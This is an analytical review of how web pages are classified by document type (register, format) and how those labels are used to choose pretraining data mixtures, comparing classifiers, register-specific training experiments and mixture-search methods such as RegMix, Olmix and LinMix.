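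The 140-million-parameter classifier was trained in two stages, first on a million pages labelled by a smaller version of Llama and then on 80,000 labelled by the 405B version. With two-stage training, accuracy on its worst format was 80.5%, compared with 74.1% without it. The classifier accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so it can usually process a whole page.

In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) used distillation to label 23.6 billion English documents. Their scheme has twelve categories, including subject, reasoning depth, education level and two versions of document type, the finer of which comes from Wettig and colleagues. Each document gets one or two labels per category. A model with 32 billion parameters labelled the training pages, and a student with half a billion parameters, trained on its labels, does the same task about 50 times faster. Labelling the full collection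 took roughly 90,000 GPU-hours.

Idahl and colleagues' system, propella-1, covers 57 languages. Its content type property has 18 possible values, and a page can have several. The definitions of all its properties run to about 8,000 words, with examples of difficult cases. The researchers have released more than three billion annotations.

All three systems report good scores, but against different references:

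| Source | Document types | Languages | Reference labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henriksson and colleagues | 25 registers and subregisters, several per page | 5 for training, 11 more for testing | People | 77% micro F1 |
| Wettig and colleagues | 24 formats, one per page | English | Llama 3.1 405B | 91.8% accuracy on pages where Llama was confident |
| Hojel and colleagues | Broad and fine versions, up to two labels each | English | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kappa of 0.83 (broad) and 0.88 (fine) on random pages |
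| Idahl and colleagues | 18 content types, several per page | 57 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.779, averaged over 17 properties |

Wettig and colleagues report accuracy only for the 79% of pages where Llama gave its chosen format a probability of at least 75%. This restriction has much the same effect as using Cleanlab to remove 24% of the CORE pages, after which the Turku classifier scored 91%. The measures differ, but both kinds of classifier seem to match their reference labels about nine times out of ten on the clearest three quarters or so of web pages.

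Kappa, which Hojel and colleagues use, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected if the annotators chose labels independently. Their rule for agreement is generous. If one model labels a page as a blog and a tutorial, and another labels it as a tutorial and a product page, they count as agreeing. The score for propella-1 has a different limitation, because it averages content type with properties such as content length and educational value.

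A classifier can also match a large model's labels when both are wrong. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since they trained their models on frontier models' annotations and tested them against another frontier model's labels. Llama isn't perfectly consistent either. When Wettig and colleagues changed the order of the categories and examples, it assigned a different format to about 3% of the pages it had labelled confidently.

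Hojel and colleagues ran one check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. They listed 30 web addresses that people had confirmed to be mainly about programming, and tested whether their labels would find the pages at those addresses. Selecting by subject found 97.1% of these pages and kept 7.61% of the whole sample. Also requiring a suitable document type removed about a third of the selected pages, leaving 4.91% of the sample, and still found 95.8% of the pages at the listed addresses. The test doesn't establish whether each page was given the right type, because reference pages and forum threads both passed.

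A sample of pages labelled by people under one of these newer schemes would allow a fairer comparison, but no one has published one. The table does not show that language models label document types more accurately than the Turku classifier does.

### What errors do to a rare type

An overall score can hide large errors in rare types, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose a developer has a million pages, of which 20,000, or 2%, are recipes. The classifier finds 70% of the recipes and wrongly labels 1% of the other pages as recipes. If π is the share of recipes, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the proportion of labelled pages that really are recipes is

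precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The classifier correctly labels 14,000 recipes. It also wrongly labels 9,800 of the 980,000 other pages as recipes, so its precision is 14,000 / 23,800, or about 59%.

If the developer now samples the pages labelled as recipes at five times their natural rate, recipes make up 10.9% of the new mixture according to the labels but 6.9% in reality. The 9,800 pages wrongly labelled as recipes also become five times as common. If the classifier relies partly on topic, many of these could be restaurant reviews or articles about food, and the developer would have raised the share of food writing as well as the share of recipes. If the developer instead removed the pages labelled as recipes, 6,000 recipes would stay in the corpus and 9,800 other pages would be lost.

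The same error rates reduce precision only slightly for a common type. If recipes made up 20% of the pages, precision would be about 95%. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, personal blogs account for 22.9% of the text, but tutorials for only 3.6% and academic writing for 2.7%. Rare types like the last two are often the ones a developer would want to increase.

Raising the threshold can improve precision. If a stricter threshold found only half of the recipes but mislabelled 0.2% of the other pages as recipes, precision would rise to about 84%. The threshold that gives the best micro F1 over all 25 labels may not suit a rare label, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each type that matters.

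The developer can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the labelled pages. A sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within 7 percentage points of the true figure. Recall takes far more work to measure, because the 6,000 missed recipes in this example are scattered among 976,200 pages without the label.

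## What models learn from each document type

Document-type labels, however accurate, are of little use for balancing a corpus unless models learn different things from different types of text. Myntti and colleagues (Conference on Language Modeling, 2025) tested this by training otherwise identical models on different registers, or types of text. The choice of register made a large difference to the models' test scores, and models trained on some combinations of registers scored higher than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The experiment gives less clear evidence about which registers caused the improvement and whether larger models would behave the same way.

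### One model for each register

The English text came from HPLT 2.0, whose pages already had register labels from the Turku classifier. The dataset has two versions, one that is only deduplicated and one that is also cleaned with heuristic rules. Models trained on the cleaned version perform slightly better, but Myntti and colleagues used the uncleaned one because cleaning rules might remove more of some registers than of others and so distort the comparison.

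The researchers collected up to 100 billion tokens for each of the nine main registers, for two subregisters (news reports, and descriptions of a thing or person), and for one hybrid class of pages labelled as both how-to and informational description. The hybrid class had only 70 billion tokens, spoken text 32 billion and lyrical text 20 billion, so the models trained on them saw the same pages more than once. They left out pages of 200 characters or fewer and, because of hardware limits, pages longer than about 300,000 words.

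The researchers trained one model on each set of pages, using Meta's Llama architecture with 1.71 billion parameters and training for 100 billion tokens. They used the same model size and settings as the FineWeb experiments, which let them compare their models with one trained on FineWeb. They also trained a model on a random sample of the HPLT text to show what a model learns from the registers in their natural proportions.

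All the models then took nine multiple-choice tests without worked examples. For each question, the testing software adjusted the probability the model assigned to each answer for the answer's length, then counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score from guessing | Registers that did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible ending for a short passage | 25% | How-to |
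| PIQA | Pick the better way to do something with physical objects | 50% | How-to |
| SIQA | Work out what people in a social situation feel, want or do next | 33% | Narrative, opinion |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to | 50% | Narrative, opinion |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions that need everyday knowledge | 20% | Opinion |
| OpenBookQA | Combine a simple science fact with other knowledge | 25% | Description, the hybrid class |
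| ARC Easy | Answer school science questions | 25% | Description, informational description |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder school science questions | 25% | Informational description |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy to US politics | 25% | Informational description |

### How each register scored

Guessing every answer would give an average of about 31% over the nine benchmarks. The trained models scored between 36% and 48%, so a gap of a few points between two models is a substantial part of what models this small can learn. The last column below gives a different average, which counts each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate benchmark.

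| Training text | Average over nine benchmarks | Average with MMLU subjects counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of how-to and informational description | 46.5% | 31.5% |
| Unfiltered HPLT text | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| Description of a thing or person (subregister) | 45.2% | 33.0% |
| Opinion | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| How-to or instructions | 44.7% | 29.4% |
| Narrative | 44.1% | 29.7% |
| Informational description | 43.7% | 33.4% |
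| Interactive discussion | 43.1% | 29.8% |
| Spoken | 42.2% | 30.4% |
| News report (subregister) | 41.8% | 30.5% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% | 27.7% |
| Machine-translated | 37.4% | 28.1% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% | 27.1% |

No main register scored as high as the unfiltered mix on the nine-benchmark average. Myntti and colleagues take this as support for the common view that models need varied training text. But the result depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. When each MMLU subject counts separately, MMLU makes up 57 of the 65 scores, and informational description alone beats the unfiltered mix.

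The two averages also reveal the MMLU scores, which the paper shows only in graphs. If A is the nine-benchmark average and B the other one, the MMLU score is

M = (65B − 9A) / 56.

This gives about 32% for informational description and 27% for how-to text, where guessing would score 25%. Myntti and colleagues had good reason to prefer the first average. Otherwise, a test on which most of their models barely beat chance would have decided the ranking. But a developer who cares mostly about exam knowledge would rank the registers quite differently.

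How-to text ranked near the top on PIQA and HellaSwag and near the bottom on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Its high scores may come partly from the benchmarks' sources, as well as from what instructions teach about physical tasks. HellaSwag takes many of its passages from WikiHow, a site of step-by-step guides, and PIQA draws on Instructables, a similar site. A model trained on how-to pages has therefore seen text in the style of these tests, even if it has never seen the questions.

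The evidence that stories teach social reasoning is weaker. The narrative model did well on SIQA, but no model improved by more than about 3 points there over training, and the model trained on the hybrid of how-to and informational text improved about as much. The narrative model barely beat chance on the harder science questions.

"Narrative" is also a very broad label. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) scored about 13 million short passages for features such as how much a passage conveys a character's thoughts, how firmly it is set in a time and place, and whether one event causes another. It found that text can be more or less narrative along several dimensions, and that narrative features are spread unevenly across sources, topics and formats. In the CORE scheme, a diary entry about a quarrel and a report on interest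 rates can both be narrative. If accounts of what people felt, like the one in the diary, help with social questions, raising the share of narrative text is an inefficient way to get more of them, because news seems to make up most of the narrative register.

Opinion text, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, did as well as how-to text on average and was strong on WinoGrande, SIQA and CommonsenseQA. This is surprising because few developers would think of it as high-quality training text. Myntti and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps reviewers and bloggers write about a wide range of everyday things and tend to give reasons for their opinions, but nobody has tested this.

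The hybrid class did better overall than either of the registers it combines. On most individual benchmarks it scored between the two, close to the better one, but it beat both on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande. A page that explains something while giving instructions may teach a model more than two pages that each do only one. Alternatively, pages with both labels may be better written or cover more useful subjects.

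The comparison between informational description and its subregister, description, is harder to interpret. The model trained on the main register got worse late in training, and most of the very long documents that the researchers excluded belonged to that register. They also list 781 billion tokens for the subregister but only 695 billion for the main register, which is impossible if every page in the subregister also counts towards the main one. The main set may have left out hybrids, in which case the two training sets differed in more than how specific their pages were.

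### Combining the registers

Myntti and colleagues then trained five more models on combinations of the registers that had done well. Each combination contained equal amounts of its registers, and each new combination added one register to the previous one. They used description instead of informational description because of the problems with the main register.

| Combination | Share of each part | Average over nine benchmarks | Average with MMLU subjects counted separately |
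|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid class, how-to, description | 33.3% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| The same plus opinion | 25% | 47.5% | 33.2% |
| The same plus narrative | 20% | 47.2% | 32.0% |
| The same plus interactive discussion | 16.7% | 46.4% | 32.5% |
| The same plus spoken | 14.3% | 46.5% | 32.5% |
| FineWeb, for comparison | | 46.6% | 33.1% |

All five combinations beat the unfiltered HPLT text on the nine-benchmark average, by between 0.6 and 1.8 points. The combination of how-to, description and opinion text, including the hybrid pages, did best. It beat FineWeb by a point and was the only one to beat the unfiltered text on both averages. Myntti and colleagues write that every combination outperformed every model trained on a single class, but the combination with forum text scored slightly below the hybrid class alone (46.36% against 46.45%).

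Adding opinion text raised the average by 0.9 points and greatly improved the CommonsenseQA score. Myntti and colleagues describe a "huge drop" on MMLU between the combination with opinion text and the others, but the difference is little more than a point. The formula above gives MMLU scores of 29.8% before they added opinion text, 30.9% with it, and 29.6% after they added narrative.

The average score fell by 0.9 points when the researchers added interactive discussion, mainly forum threads. They say that both forum and spoken text led to drops, but the score rose by 0.1 points when they added spoken text. That rise is too small to show that spoken text helped, and it gives no sign of further harm.

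### The disagreement over news

News reports scored below every main register except persuasion, machine translation and lyrics. Myntti and colleagues point out that this conflicts with a Norwegian study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The study was part of a project in which Norway's government asked the National Library how much copyrighted books and newspapers contribute to language models, to help it design a payment scheme for authors. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model without publishers' restricted material, then trained copies of it further on different kinds of publication. Training on newspapers improved the model's total score by 6.4%, while training on fiction lowered it by 1.4% but made the model's writing more varied.

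The total combines nine skills, and the newspapers did not improve all of them:

| Skill | Before | After training on newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian grammar, punctuation and idioms | 38.3 | 58.2 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 37.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 |
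| Summarisation | 32.5 | 29.3 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 |

Most of the improvement was in Norwegian language skills and translation, which Myntti and colleagues didn't test. On the skills closest to their benchmarks, world knowledge and commonsense reasoning, newspapers made little difference or slightly hurt performance. So the studies conflict much less than their main results suggest. Professional editors check a newspaper's grammar and commas, so it makes sense that a model trained on newspapers would learn to write correct Norwegian without learning much about everyday physics.

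The designs also differ. The Turku model was trained only on news, while the Norwegian model had already been trained on a broad corpus that included some newspapers. De la Rosa and colleagues also compared the copy with a model that had 10,000 fewer training steps, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The fiction copy had the same number of extra steps but did worse than that model, which suggests that extra training alone wasn't enough to produce the improvement.

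In a Swedish study, news on its own was the worst choice of training text, even for newspaper work. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, gave existing models further training on articles from the publisher Bonnier News and tested them on six tasks, including writing headlines and answering quiz questions. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on news alone lowered its average score from 39.7 to 37.0. When equal parts of code, English and other Swedish text replaced 30% of the news, the average rose to 41.5. A mixture with English and other Swedish text but no code scored 39.0, which was better than news alone but still below the original model's 39.7.

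Training on the best mixture raised an 8-billion-parameter model's quiz score from 60.1 to 68.9, but lowered its score on a Swedish version of MMLU from 58.1 to 30.6 and on a Swedish HellaSwag from 43.7 to 17.7. When Borggren and colleagues used a method that limits how far training can change the model, those two scores fell only to 53.3 and 36.8, and the quiz score rose even higher. Much of the damage therefore came from overwriting what the model already knew, which can't happen when a model is trained from scratch.

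Removing news from a mixture also seems to do little harm. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) removed the pages of 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the tokens, from the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on ten benchmarks, including all nine that the Turku group used, fell from 42.8% to 42.6%. The study selected pages by publisher rather than document type, so news reports republished on other sites stayed in. Removing 4% of the tokens would also have little effect on the average unless those pages were exceptionally valuable.

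### Other explanations for the results

Each score in the Turku experiment comes from a single training run, and Myntti and colleagues don't report how much scores would vary across repeated runs. Fan and colleagues' results for models of similar size give a rough idea of this variation. When they removed 8% of the training text, from sites that had opted out of crawling, the score on WinoGrande rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, which is hard to explain except largely by chance. The average over ten benchmarks moved by only 0.3 points. The 9-point gap between opinion and lyrical text is therefore reliable, and the 0.9-point changes from opinion and forum text are probably real. Many of the smaller differences between combinations could be noise.

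Because the parts of each combination were equal, adding a register reduced the share of every other one. Adding forum text as a sixth part reduced opinion text from 20% to 16.7%. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that the lower score might mean forum threads do harm, or only that they are less useful than the text they replaced. The result for opinion is ambiguous for the same reason. In the three-part combination, two thirds of the text gave instructions, so almost any other text might have helped. Training a model with ordinary web text in place of the opinion pages would have shown how much of the improvement came from opinion itself.

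The combinations may also have beaten the unfiltered text mostly because of what they left out. Persuasion, machine translation and lyrics had the three lowest scores and, going by the listed token counts, make up about a quarter of the text in the main registers. Removing just those three might have produced much of the improvement without careful balancing, but the researchers didn't train a model to test this. This explanation is weaker for the comparison with FineWeb, which its makers had already filtered. However, FineWeb comes from a different collection of pages, so the model trained on it differs in more than the mix of registers.

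Myntti and colleagues chose which registers to combine after seeing how each one scored on the same nine benchmarks, which favours the combinations. FineWeb had a similar advantage, because its makers used these benchmarks to choose their filters. Neither result shows how the models would do on a test that was not used to select their data.

The nine benchmarks don't test poetry or conversation. A model would presumably learn how people answer each other from forum threads and interviews, so the low value of these registers here applies only to multiple-choice questions. A developer building a chatbot could reasonably keep them.

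Repetition probably doesn't explain much of the difference between registers. The spoken model was trained on its text about three times, and earlier studies found that up to four repetitions make little difference. The lyrical model was trained on its text about five times, but it already had the lowest score after 2 billion tokens, before any repetition. Errors by the classifier, which is least reliable on lyrical and spoken pages, would more likely reduce the differences between registers than create them. Copies of benchmark questions on the web are a greater concern. If they are concentrated in one register, such as on a site of science questions that the classifier labels as informational, the model trained on that register would score higher because it had memorised answers. Myntti and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't check for it.

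Larger models trained on more text may depend less on the mixture. In the Norwegian study, adding restricted books and newspapers, along with more web text, raised the total score by 6.7% for models trained from scratch, but by only 0.6% for models that started from the already extensively trained Mistral 7B. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that extra text brings diminishing returns, or that Mistral's training data already included similar material. Either way, the size of the differences in a 1.71-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to their size in a commercial model.

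### Partial tests from 2026

No one seems to have repeated the Turku experiment with larger models or in another language. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), the closest test outside English, gave nine existing models further training on either formal or informal Québec French. Formal text gave scores 5.3 points higher on average on a test of Québec expressions. Informal text lowered that score in eight of the nine models but raised the score on a similar test of standard French expressions in all nine. Neither had much effect on grammar. With only 30 million tokens per model, the study shows how registers adjust a trained model, not what they teach a new one. But it supports the finding that a register's value depends on the test. A developer who tested only standard French would have chosen informal text, which made most of the models worse on Québec expressions.

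Registers also differ in subject matter, and none of these experiments separates the effect of a page's form from that of its content. Rewriting the same pages in different forms comes closer. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), language models rewrote web text in various formats, and some of their instructions forbade adding or altering details. Models trained on text rewritten as tutorials, FAQs, tables or maths problems did better than models trained on curated web pages. This fits the good results for how-to and informational text, and suggests that form itself matters. But rewriting also removes clutter and clumsy sentences, and turning a page into a maths problem changes more than its form, so the improvement can't all be due to document type.

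## Choosing the mix of document types for an intended use

Myntti and colleagues compared five mixtures, each combining registers in equal parts. A developer who can set the share of each of 24 document types has too many possible mixtures to train a large model on each one. The usual solution is to train many small models on random mixtures and use their results to predict which mixture would work best. When Wettig and colleagues did this with document types, the chosen mixture raised a larger model's average benchmark score by 1.8 points. The best mixture differed greatly from one benchmark to another, so a developer has to decide what the model is for before choosing a mixture.

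### How to search for a mixture

Let w = (w₁, …, wₙ) be the shares in a mixture, which add up to 1. If θ(w) is the model that results from training on mixture w, and L measures how badly a model does the intended job, the best mixture is

w* = arg min L(θ(w)).

In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain that finding the best mixture directly is usually impractical because each candidate would need its own full training run. Many methods therefore use proxy models, which resemble the planned model but are much smaller and take less compute to train.

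The intended use enters through L. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is a poor choice when the proxy models are tiny, since they mostly guess. Their loss on the correct answer is more informative, because it can fall long before their accuracy rises. Researchers usually measure it in bits per byte:

BPB = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / (length of the answer in bytes).

For example, if a model gives a 20-byte answer a probability of about one in a million, its loss is 1 bit per byte. A higher probability gives a lower loss.

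Wettig and colleagues used RegMix, a method introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2024. They drew 512 random mixtures of the 24 formats and trained a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each. To stop the largest formats from dominating, they first flattened the corpus's proportions by taking their square roots. Personal blogs are 57 times as common as FAQs in the corpus, but only about 7.6 times as common after flattening. Some mixtures stayed close to the flattened proportions, while others consisted mostly of a few formats.

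The researchers then fitted a regression model that predicts the loss from the 24 shares. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it, and can estimate the loss for a new mixture almost instantly. They generated half a million candidate mixtures in each of 15 rounds, using the best from one round to decide where to search in the next. The original version of RegMix gave different results with different random seeds, so they added a small penalty for moving away from the natural proportions.

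The amount of available text also limited the search for a mixture. The researchers had 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text and needed about 30 billion for the final training run. To avoid repeating documents, they excluded any mixture that raised a format to more than 6.5 times its natural share.

In a separate check, they fitted the regression without 50 of the mixtures and used it to predict the losses for those 50. The rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.86 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag. The regression therefore predicts the results of other small models well, but this doesn't show that the same ranking holds for large ones. The 512 training runs took about 360 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly twice as much as training one of the 1.4-billion-parameter models used to test the chosen mixture, but negligible compared with training a commercial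 model.

### Different mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag

Wettig and colleagues searched for one mixture to suit MMLU's exam questions, one to suit HellaSwag, and one to suit both. The table gives the percentage shares of ten of the 24 formats.

| Format | Natural share | For MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
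| News article | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Q&A forum | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

For MMLU, the search raised the share of academic writing sixfold. For HellaSwag, it cut that share by almost a third and raised tutorials to more than five times their natural share. The topics differed just as much. Science and technology, which made up 4.1% of the corpus, rose to 26.3% for MMLU but fell to 2.3% for HellaSwag. Home and hobbies, at 5.9% of the corpus, fell to 1.1% for MMLU and rose to 16.5% for HellaSwag.

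These results agree with those of the Turku group, whose how-to model did well on HellaSwag and whose informational model did well on MMLU. Both studies also found little value in sales pages and news. They used different web collections, labels and methods, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of one classifier. They seem to disagree about opinion, which helped in the Turku experiment, while user reviews disappeared from two of the three mixtures here. But the CORE scheme also counts opinion blogs as opinion, which presumably fall under personal blogs in Wettig and colleagues' scheme.

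A format's share in the chosen mixture is an unreliable measure of its value. The share of personal blogs rose in each single-benchmark mixture but fell in the joint one, probably because tutorials and academic writing together took up 37% of it. Academic writing reached 6.3 times its natural share, close to the limit of 6.5, so its share might have been larger if more of it had been available.

### Combining topic and document type

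With 24 topics and 24 formats there are 576 pairs, such as tutorials about food. Wettig and colleagues expected a search over all of them to be expensive and sensitive to noise, so they searched for the topic shares and format shares separately and multiplied the results:

P(topic, format) = P(topic) × P(format).

This rule gives every topic the same mix of formats. The low mutual information between topic and format, about 0.10, partly supports it. When the researchers raised the share of a format in their trial mixtures, the topics changed little on average, so the benefit they measured came mostly from the format and whatever else distinguishes those pages. If all academic writing had been about science, both searches would have measured the benefit of the same pages, and multiplying the results would have counted it twice.

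Mutual information describes only which pages are in the corpus, not whether a format is equally useful in every topic. A model might learn a lot from cooking tutorials and very little from software tutorials, but the rule would still give tutorials the same share of both topics.

The rule can also require more text than exists. Suppose the searches give a topic a share of 20% and a format a share of 10%. Their combination should then make up 2% of the training text, or 0.58 billion of 29 billion tokens. If only 0.4 billion exist, a developer following Wettig and colleagues' procedure would use all of them and increase everything else to fill the gap. The other combinations would supply 28.6 billion tokens instead of 28.42 billion, an increase of 0.6%. The scarce combination's share would be 1.4% instead of 2%, and the format's total share would fall from 10% to about 9.4%. Alternatively,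 the developer could keep the planned mixture by using each of the scarce documents 1.45 times on average.

Shortages are most likely for the pairs of topic and document type that the searches increase most, because the two increases multiply. In the mixture for both benchmarks, science and technology rises to about 6.1 times its natural share and academic writing to 6.3 times. If the two were independent, scientific papers would have to reach about 38 times their natural share. The real shortage is probably smaller, since academic writing is likely to be more common in science than in most topics.

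### The effect on benchmark scores

To test the mixtures, Wettig and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each and evaluated them on nine benchmarks, with five worked examples per question. The mixtures below were designed for MMLU and HellaSwag together. The clusters are 24 groups of similar pages formed by a program.

| What the mixture reweights | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average over nine benchmarks |
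|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random sample) | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Clusters | 31.8% | 59.4% | 53.2% |
| Formats | 31.7% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Topics | 31.4% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Topics and formats | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |

Reweighting formats improved scores on both target benchmarks and six of the seven others. The score on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, fell from 49.9% to 47.4%. Reweighting topics gave a slightly higher average, mainly because scores on the two sets of school science questions rose by 7 to 8 points, but it lowered the HellaSwag score. Reweighting both raised the average 3.0 points above the baseline, somewhat less than the sum of the separate gains.

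The clusters did nearly as well as the formats, so most of the gain from formats didn't require labels. But clusters can't be multiplied with formats in any obvious way. The researchers report one score per mixture with no margin of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point between clusters, formats and topics could easily be chance.

The combination did less well on a broader set of tests, where adding formats to topics brought no improvement. On a normalised average of 22 tasks used by the DCLM project, the random sample scored 26.1, formats 27.1, topics 28.5, and topics and formats together 28.2. Wettig and colleagues caution that models of this size score close to chance on some of these tasks, and that others involve manipulating symbols, for which MMLU and HellaSwag are probably poor guides.

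The choice of target mattered more than any of these differences. When the researchers designed the combined mixture for MMLU alone, the model scored 33.2% on MMLU and 54.1% on HellaSwag. When they designed it for HellaSwag alone, the model scored 30.2% and 61.4%. Each mixture improved the score on its own target, but compared with the random sample, the MMLU mixture lowered the HellaSwag score by 3.4 points and the HellaSwag mixture did not raise the MMLU score. This is direct evidence that the mixture changes what a model does well, at least for small models and multiple-choice questions.

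### Newer methods and the categories they use

Much of the later work improves the search but doesn't include document types. *Topic Over Source* (2025) compared mixing by topic with mixing by source, meaning the collection a document came from. It reports better results with topics, both for RegMix and for a simple rule that flattens the natural proportions. It attributes this to the mix of useful and less useful topics within a source, which a single weight can't separate. The same problem arises within a topic. A recipe and a restaurant's advertisement are both about food, so a developer who mixes only by topic has to raise or lower their shares together.

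In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) studied how to design the search for a mixture while developing the data for Olmo 3. They divided web text by WebOrganizer's topics, and later added parts defined by source and programming language. Proxy models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures in much the same order as models with a billion, with correlations of about 0.9, but proxies with a million parameters were unreliable. The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of parts, and they recommend at least 3(n + 1) runs for n parts. That is 75 runs for 24 topics, compared with Wettig and colleagues' 512, and 1,731 for all 576 pairs of topic and format.

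The saving depends on using a simpler regression than RegMix's trees. For each task i, Chen and colleagues predict the loss as

Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁w₁ + … + aᵢₙwₙ),

where the constants c and a come from the proxy runs. They then minimise the average over all tasks, again with a penalty for leaving the natural proportions. In a test with 64 parts, their most thorough search improved the average loss by 12.2% over natural proportions. A cheaper version, which kept old shares fixed when new datasets arrived, achieved 11.6% with about a quarter of the runs. The 52 tasks included mathematics and code, and the 64 parts included mathematical text and 15 programming languages, so these gains don't measure the value of rebalancing ordinary web pages.

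The most useful recent evidence on document types comes from *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026), which mixed topics and formats jointly instead of multiplying separate results. It kept the 288 largest of the 576 topic-format pairs, which cover 94% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. With so many pairs, random mixtures all end up close to the natural proportions, so the proxy models' results barely differ. Baniecki and colleagues instead filled each trial mixture by taking pairs in random order and giving each its maximum share until the mixture was full, so that all pairs except at most one were either at their limit or absent. The results then differed enough for a linear regression to estimate the value of each pair with its own coefficient.

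| What the mixture reweights | Method | ARC accuracy | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 topics | RegMix | 49.6% | 56.3% |
| 24 topics | Olmix | 48.6% | 55.0% |
| 24 topics | LinMix | 51.0% | 56.8% |
| 288 topic-format pairs | RegMix | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| 288 topic-format pairs | Olmix | 43.5% | 55.0% |
| 288 topic-format pairs | LinMix | 51.1% | 61.5% |

Natural proportions gave about 44% on ARC, the school science questions, and 54% on HellaSwag. With LinMix, dividing the topics by format added 4.7 points on HellaSwag and almost nothing on ARC. This makes sense if science questions mainly test subject knowledge, while HellaSwag scores depend on familiarity with a certain kind of text, such as tutorials. With the other two methods, the finer division mostly lowered scores or made no difference, so more detailed labels are worth having only if the search can use them.

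The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers trained 1,024 proxy models with 60 million parameters for the 288 pairs, but only 512 with 30 million parameters for the topics, so the better proxies may account for part of the HellaSwag gain. They also trained each final model only once. They ran RegMix and Olmix directly on the pairs, so it's unclear how well Wettig and colleagues' product rule would have done in the same test.

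Researchers disagree about whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, show that the ranking of some sources reversed when they trained on ten times as much data. They were arguing for a rival method that adjusts the shares during a single proxy run. Their finding is also compatible with the high correlations in *Olmix*, since two sources can change places without much effect on the ranking of whole mixtures. But Olmo 3's developers used proxies with 30 million parameters to choose the data for a model with 32 billion, about a thousand times the size, and the published correlations come from a much smaller difference in model size.

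| Work | How it divides the corpus | Includes document type? |
|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | Topic, format, both, or clusters | Yes |
| *Topic Over Source* | Source or topic | No |
| Chen and colleagues (Olmix) | Topic, source and programming language | No |
| Baniecki and colleagues (LinMix) | Topic, or topic and format together | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Source | No |

In the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) found no way of dividing a corpus that is known to be best in general. They describe divisions by source, topic, similarity of meaning, and how each document would change the model during training. They point out that people may separate documents that teach a model the same thing, or group documents that teach it different things. They also stress that a better search for the mix can't make up for a distinction that the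 categories leave out. That is a good reason to try document types, but only experiments like LinMix can establish whether the distinction matters for a given purpose.

### What developers of open models have reweighted

Some of Olmo 3's developers also worked on WebOrganizer, so the team had a classifier for both topic and format, but Ettinger and colleagues write that they divided their web text only by topic. They don't give a reason in their account of the web data, though using both would have multiplied the number of parts, which was already 480 because they had split each topic into 20 levels of quality.

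They did rebalance some document types indirectly, because several of their sources contain mostly one kind of document. Code from GitHub made up 1.5% of the available text and 6.9% of the training mixture, so each file appeared about three times on average. Web pages with mathematical content rose from 0.4% to 2.6%, and academic PDFs from 10.4% to 13.6%. General web pages fell from 87% to 76%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks stayed at 0.04%, although developers have often raised the share of encyclopedias, assuming they are high-quality text.

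This approach works for document types that come in separate collections. Tutorials, reviews and forum threads are scattered across the crawl, so developers need a classifier to identify them before they can set their shares.

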